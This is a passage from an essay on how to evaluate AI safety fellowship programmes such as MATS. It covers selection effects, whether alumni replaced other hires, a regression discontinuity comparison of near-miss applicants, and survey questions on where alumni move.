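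Alumni are probably better at saying how a programme helped than whether they needed it. When MATS asked in 2025, 32 respondents named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS concluded that people credit contacts and credentials more than skills, which is right if you add up the CVs, contacts and references, though skills were the most common single answer. The difference matters because better skills can improve a researcher's work, while a stronger CV may only help her get a job that another applicant would have taken.

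### Selection effects

A programme's alumni may do well because it picked people who were likely to succeed anyway, which is called a selection effect. Suppose a fellowship admits 20 people and 14 of them (70%) work in AI safety 18 months later. If 12 of the 14 would have done so without the fellowship, it added two people, or 10 percentage points, and the other 60 points come from selection. An alumni survey can't separate the fellowship's effect from selection because it only reaches people who got in.

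Alumni have been through two rounds of selection. They chose to apply, which already sets them apart from most graduates, and the programme then chose among the applicants. Comparing alumni with computer science graduates in general would not account for either round.

Thomas-Walters gives the most weight to the finding that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people who would do research unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field without the programme. This seems right, although some of them may have had savings, and the other 70% did not say they would have come unpaid.

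Kidd doesn't deny that MATS picks the strongest applicants it can find, but he argues that anyone with a better option, such as a full-time job at UK AISI or Apollo Research, would take it instead. That is good evidence that most fellows couldn't get those jobs when they accepted the fellowship, but it doesn't show where they would have been a year later without MATS.

### Would someone else have done the job?

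The doubt a commenter raised about Talos fellows applies to every programme. Thomas-Walters thinks a placement only counts as growth if the fellow wouldn't have entered the field otherwise and nobody equally good would have taken her job. None of the 17 programmes has published anything on the second condition.

The two tests can make a headline figure much smaller. Suppose 20 alumni have jobs in AI safety. If eight of them wouldn't have entered the field without the programme, and five of those eight jobs would have gone to someone just as good, the programme added three people. It may also have helped the other 17, for instance by getting them hired sooner, but that claim needs its own evidence.

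How often alumni are easy to replace depends on what employers are short of. If employers mainly lack senior supervisors, as the interviews by MATS Research suggest, another capable junior applicant adds little. The same is true at some larger organisations that had room to grow but couldn't get permission for more posts. But a programme that produces people who need little supervision may well give employers something they can't get elsewhere.

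Employers are the people to ask. Thomas-Walters suggests that hiring managers report, when they make an offer, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if this candidate hadn't applied. She also suggests checking how long vacancies stay open and how often employers readvertise them. The only organisation she found that comes close to providing this kind of evidence is 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases in which its headhunting led an employer to hire someone it wasn't otherwise considering.

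Founders pass this test more easily because they create jobs instead of filling existing ones, though they still compete for grants and staff.

### Comparing people on either side of the threshold

To find out whether people would have entered the field anyway, Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design. It compares people who scored just above the level needed for admission with near-miss applicants, who scored just below it. The two groups should be very similar apart from the fact that only one of them attended, so a sudden jump in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the programme:

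effect = outcome just above the threshold − outcome just below it

The comparison can be valid even if applicants with higher scores do better on average, as long as their prospects improve gradually with score and don't jump at the admission cutoff. It also requires that nobody raises a favourite candidate's score from 69 to 70 to get them admitted.

Some evidence suggests that scores near the threshold reveal little about people anyway. For *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, a 2023 post, an anonymous senior researcher gave two ratings to each of 60 junior people they had once met, one for their impression at the time and one for their current view. The average rating barely changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, and most ratings lay between 5 and 8. The two people who now looked best had once seemed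 "somewhat above average" and "below average". Thomas-Walters cites these results but leaves out the researcher's warning that they had guessed the earlier ratings from memory and didn't take the exercise too seriously.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* is better evidence because it uses real applications. In three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows, the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. (The summary gives the figure as under 25%, which is true of only one cohort.) MATS concludes that it can hope to spot people who are unlikely to do well, but that ranking people within the top fifth is largely guesswork. However, the study covers only people who were admitted, and applications may predict more across the whole applicant pool.

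#### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a programme scores its applicants out of 100 and admits the 30 people who score 70 or more. After 18 months, 24 of the 30 work in AI safety, so the programme advertises a placement rate of 80%.

An evaluator looks only at people within five points of the admission threshold and finds 12 on each side. Seven of the 12 who got in (58%) work in the field, as do five of the 12 who didn't (42%). The gap is 17 percentage points, much smaller than you might expect from the 80% figure.

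Part of that gap may still be a selection effect, because the people who got in scored about five points higher on average. If each extra point of score goes with a success rate one percentage point higher, the difference in scores accounts for five of the 17 percentage points, and the jump at the threshold is about 12. The full method therefore fits a line through the results on each side and measures the gap between the lines at the threshold, instead of subtracting one average from the other.

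Chance is the bigger problem, because the gap could have been zero if one person in each group had chosen differently. The table shows the 95% range for the simple 17-point gap as the groups get larger, assuming the shares stay the same.

| People on each side | Where they might come from | Plausible range for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | One cohort, close to the threshold | −23 to +56 points |
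| 30 | One whole cohort and the 30 best rejected applicants | −8 to +42 points |
| 120 | Ten cohorts, close to the threshold | +4 to +29 points |

A cohort of 30 therefore can't settle much, even if the evaluator uses everyone in it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 17 points, you would need about 137 people on each side, or 12 such cohorts, and ARENA has run eight. Detecting a true gap of 10 points would take about 390 on each side, and fitting the lines properly would take even more. Finding no clear effect in one cohort would be almost no evidence about whether the programme works, but people could easily read it as proof that it doesn't.

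Thomas-Walters therefore wants programmes to pool their data. Programmes score applicants differently, so an evaluator would record how far each applicant was from their own programme's threshold, compare applicants within each programme, and then average the results. But the average can hide differences between programmes. If one fellowship raises people's chances by 30 percentage points and another has no effect, the pooled estimate is 15 points.

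#### How it would work with real programmes

Much of the data already exists. Programmes have old application scores, and an evaluator can look up jobs and publications online without a survey. Thomas-Walters points out that applicants gave their details for an admissions decision, so a programme would need either their consent or a documented legal justification to use them in research. For future rounds, she suggests adding a consent tick box to the application form. She also recommends publishing the plan before anyone sees the results, and having someone judge the outcomes without knowing who got in. LinkedIn profiles often list the fellowship, so an assistant would have to remove that line before the judge sees them.

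She overstates how readily available the comparison groups are. She says every programme in the audit rejects a large majority of its applicants, but BlueDot admitted 342 of 450 applicants to its 2022 course, and AI Safety Camp says it accepts any project that meets a minimum standard. She also says a MATS cohort has 60 people, but cohorts are now about twice that size.

Comparing admitted applicants with near-misses is promising at MATS but difficult in practice. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list. Those 63 are an obvious group of near-misses, but groups of mentors each ranked their own applicants, so there was no single threshold for offers. An earlier stage did have a single threshold, based on a combined score that reduced the pool to about 600. It's of little use because mentors almost never ranked people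 near the bottom of the 600, so the comparison would mostly be between two groups of people who didn't get in.

That leaves a simple comparison of the 120 with the 63. Its margin of error would be about 15 points either way, small enough to detect a large effect. The 18-month results would be available in late 2027.

Some applicants who narrowly miss a place at MATS apply again, and MATS found that returning applicants do better than first-timers. Others get into another fellowship. An evaluator shouldn't exclude these people, since that would leave only the ones who gave up or found something else. But including them means the result measures the effect of getting into MATS compared with the next best option, which could be three months at Pivotal. A small effect might then just mean that the two programmes are about equally good.

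### The objections

Kidd says that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, not to be the only reason they get there. A count at 18 months could miss the time saved. If fellows typically found a job after six months and applicants who narrowly missed a place found one after 14, the two groups might look the same at 18 months, even though the programme had got fellows into work eight months sooner. Thomas-Walters replied that the time until someone's first job is easy to observe and can be compared in the same way, so an evaluator only has to record when each job began.

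He objected more strongly to admitting people at random, which the global health commenter had proposed as a better test. He argued that mentors at MATS are volunteers who choose their own fellows and wouldn't accept a lottery, and that the field can't risk a weaker cohort when AI may be only a few years from matching human abilities. He has a point about the mentors, but as Thomas-Walters answered, a study of past applicants needs no lottery and doesn't change any cohort. Another commenter suggested a compromise: a programme could announce in advance that it will use a lottery only for applicants it can't clearly rank. That would give a cleaner comparison than a threshold, though the numbers would still be small.

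Someone who has rated applicants for ML4Good objected that its threshold isn't arbitrary. The organisers set an absolute bar, so if 15 of 100 applicants pass, they run the camp for 15 even if they have room for 25. The method still works, because it needs a threshold but the reason for the threshold doesn't matter. The commenter also agreed that the 15th and 16th applicants are usually about equally good.

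The same commenter also raised a more serious objection, that a study of people near the admission threshold would never include the best participants. The commenter argued that ML4Good mostly runs its camps for the top three, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make more difference to those who barely got in.

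Neither of them has data on this, and the answer depends on how unequal people's contributions are. If the best participant's work is worth 20 times as much as a borderline participant's, then raising the best participant's chance of entering the field by two percentage points is worth as much as raising the borderline participant's by 40. Even a very large study of borderline applicants couldn't detect the effect on the best participant. Its result would help a funder decide whether a programme should admit 70 people instead of 60, as Thomas-Walters acknowledges, but not whether the programme should exist.

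Programmes also may not know who their best people are. The senior researcher who rated 60 people badly underestimated at least one of the two best, although the commenter had never seen anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted turn out to be in the top tenth.

A further objection is that selection is useful in itself. If a fellowship finds the 30 most promising people among 500, employers don't have to. Thomas-Walters accepted this and suggested asking hiring managers what it would have cost them to find the same person. MATS Research's interviews suggest that employers value fellowships partly for this. But if that is the main benefit, there may be cheaper ways to provide it. Some of the employers proposed four-week work trials, which could assess four or five times as many people, but others found that even three months was too short to tell who could do independent research.

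The value of selection also creates a problem for the threshold comparison that the debate didn't cover. If two equally good applicants want the same job, and the employer hires one because she got into the fellowship, the study records one success above the threshold and one failure below it. That looks like a large effect, but there is still only one job and one person doing it. A regression discontinuity can show whether a programme changes who works in AI safety, but finding out whether it changes how much work gets done would require asking employers.

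### Questions about migration

An alumni survey cannot show where alumni live unless it collects their location, even with a perfect response rate and a good comparison group. The outcomes MATS took from its 2025 survey were publications, conference papers, funding and type of employer, with no city or country. Finding out whether European programmes send people abroad would take about five more survey questions.

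| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Which city did you live in when you applied? | Without it, someone who moved to London looks the same as someone who grew up there |
| Where did you live during the programme? | Online participants may never have left home |
| Where did you live 12 and 24 months after it ended? | A temporary stay on a short visa isn't a move, and fixed dates make cohorts comparable |
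| What was the main reason for each move? | A job, a degree, a visa and a partner call for different responses |
| Did you want to move but find that you couldn't? | People who stayed against their wishes would otherwise count as people who chose Europe |

Profile tracking could show where most alumni live, but not why. The reasons matter to anyone who wants to keep researchers in Europe, because more jobs in Paris would not have kept someone who left to join her husband in San Francisco. Most surveys would include questions about moving only for people who had moved, so they would miss those who stayed but would leave if they could. That group may be quite large, since many fellows on the 2024 MATS extension had worries about location, including American visas.

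Comparing alumni with near-miss applicants would help here as well. Suppose 30 people from continental Europe attend a fellowship in London, and 12 live there two years later. The programme could report that 40% of its continental alumni moved to London. But if nine of 30 near-miss applicants from the continent had also moved there, the programme might account for only three of the 12 moves, and with groups this small, that difference could be due to chance.

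Programmes would have to be careful when publishing the answers. A cohort of 30 may include only one Estonian, and a table showing that she moved to San Francisco for personal reasons would identify her to the rest of the cohort. Publishing regions instead of cities and combining several cohorts would avoid this and still show how many people had left Europe.
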